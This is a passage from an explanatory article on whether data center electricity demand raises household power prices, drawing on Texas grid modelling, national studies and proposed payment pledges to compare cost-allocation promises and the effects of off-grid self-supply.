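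They expected data centers to have had little effect on gas prices, partly because exports linked the US market to a much larger world market. But they note that a 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz pushed US export terminals to their limits, which cut the domestic market off from the world market again. Extra gas demand from US data centers may therefore affect domestic prices more than it did before 2025.

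### Texas in 2030

In their Texas study, published in November, Zhou and colleagues modeled the kind of rapid growth that Watten and colleagues warned about. In the main case, described earlier, household prices rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. Wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a summer month would pay $16.40 more.

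Zhou and colleagues first used a computer model to find the cheapest combination of new plants and lines that could serve the data centers. Then they calculated wholesale prices, estimated the cost of strengthening the grid and divided that cost among customers. The grid work would require $32.4 billion of investment, or $2.7 billion a year. Data centers would pay about $820 million of the annual cost, and other customers would pay the rest. If the rules exempted data centers from this cost, other customers would owe that $820 million too, raising the increase to 1.87 cents.

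The location of new power plants matters more. Building gas plants beside the data centers cuts the increase to 0.92 cents. Almost all of the savings come from the wholesale part, which drops from 1.12 to 0.46 cents, while the transmission part drops only from 0.52 to 0.45 cents. But if gas plants at those sites cost 25 percent more than elsewhere, the cheapest plan again relies mostly on new transmission lines.

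The wholesale part is also more uncertain. The main result leaves out the very high prices that would occur in a few hours of extreme scarcity. When Zhou and colleagues added the Texas grid's rules for pricing scarce reserves, the wholesale part was 0.81 cents with 2023 weather but between 2.34 and 2.89 cents with the weather of the four previous years. The study is a warning about what could happen under particular conditions, not a forecast of household bills.

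### How both studies can be right

The two studies cover different amounts of growth. Watten and colleagues studied a ten-year period in which companies added 21.3 gigawatts of data center capacity across the 48 contiguous states, while Zhou and colleagues modeled adding 38.9 gigawatts in Texas alone. A grid with spare capacity can absorb the first few large customers cheaply but then need expensive new plants and lines for the next ones.

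In the Texas model, the wholesale part of the increase in household prices is 1.12 cents with all of the announced demand, 0.76 cents with three-quarters of it, and 0.71 cents with half. The last quarter of the demand adds 0.36 cents, about a third of the wholesale increase, while going from half to three-quarters adds only 0.05 cents.

The studies also measure different costs. Watten and colleagues used the whole retail price, so their estimate includes the savings from spreading the cost of existing lines and equipment over more demand. Zhou and colleagues added up higher wholesale prices and the cost of new grid work. They don't appear to have subtracted those savings, so the net increase in bills could be smaller than 1.64 cents.

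*AI for AI*, by Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, models a market like Texas's, where data center demand grows by 6 gigawatts a year and other demand by 3 percent. In the model, the wholesale price doubles from $30 to $60 per MWh in ten years if nobody builds new plants, but falls if supply grows fast enough. The historical finding of lower prices is therefore a poor guide to places where demand is now growing much faster than supply.

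### Which payment promises matter most

The table uses the Texas results to compare the main promises in the draft and the Pledge. It shows how much of the 1.64-cent increase each promise could remove if companies fully carried it out.

| Promise | Effect on households in the Texas model |
|---|---|
| Pay for all grid upgrades | Removes 0.52 cents |
| Put new gas plants beside the data centers | Removes 0.72 cents |
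| Do both | Removes 1.18 cents, leaving 0.46 |
| Pay for unused power and equipment | No effect, because the model assumes every data center opens |

The promise about new generation could be the most valuable, but only if companies build the right plants in the right places, which neither the draft nor the Pledge requires. The 0.72-cent reduction comes from putting plants closer to the demand. Paying for a plant wouldn't alone produce it, because the main case already assumes that investors build enough plants and lines to serve everyone.

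A promise to pay for grid upgrades is more dependable because a regulator can turn it into a charge. Its value also depends on where the data center is built. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues placed 5 gigawatts of demand at six sites. The cheapest combination of new plants and lines cost $137 million a year at Austin and $252 million at Childress, in a remote part of northern Texas. But the average wholesale price rose by $4.10 to $4.60 per MWh wherever they put the demand. A company that chose a site like Austin would therefore owe less for infrastructure but raise other customers' energy prices almost as much.

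This ranking applies to markets like Texas's. Where utilities own their power plants, abandoned projects are the bigger danger, so long-term contracts, minimum payments and collateral matter more. In their commentary on the Pledge, Klaus and MacCarthy call the promise to pay for unused power "crucial" for this reason.

### Does leaving the grid raise other people's bills?

A common objection to data centers supplying their own power is that other customers will have to pay the grid's fixed costs alone. That depends on whether the data center was ever a grid customer.

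If a new data center never connects, the utility's costs and sales don't change. In the worked example, other customers would go on paying $100 per MWh, instead of the $96 they would have paid if the data center had connected and been cheap to serve, or the $108 if it had been expensive.

The objection holds for data centers that leave after the utility has built for them. The utility loses the sales but most of the investment remains, so in the cheap case the price rises from $96 to $110, the same as if the data center had never opened. The GRID Act could cause this problem because it would make existing data centers leave within ten years. An exit fee could prevent it by making the owner pay its share of the remaining investment.

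Partial self-supply is harder to price. Suppose a 500 MW data center has its own gas plant and uses the grid only when that plant fails, for 200 hours a year. It would buy 100,000 MWh a year, but the utility would need to keep 500 MW available. At the earlier charge of $15 a month per kilowatt, reserving that capacity would cost $90 million a year. If the data center paid only for the energy it used, other customers would cover most of the $90 million. A utility can solve this rate design problem by charging for reserved capacity.

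Where power is already scarce, an off-grid data center may help households. Zhou and colleagues assumed that every project would draw its power from the Texas grid. Their results with fewer data centers suggest that if a quarter of the demand stayed off the grid, the wholesale part of the increase would be about a third smaller. That estimate leaves out competition for fuel and equipment. Amazon's project alone would need more generating capacity than PJM lacked after its July auction, and utilities elsewhere can't install the turbines that Amazon buys for West Texas.

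Pomerantz would rather have governments offer faster grid connections to data centers that pay for their power in ways that benefit all customers. The draft compact included faster connections, but such an exchange would work only if utilities had enough capacity. Keeping data centers on the grid can lower bills when utilities have that capacity. Otherwise, a new data center can raise bills either by connecting to the grid or by staying off it and competing with the utility for turbines.
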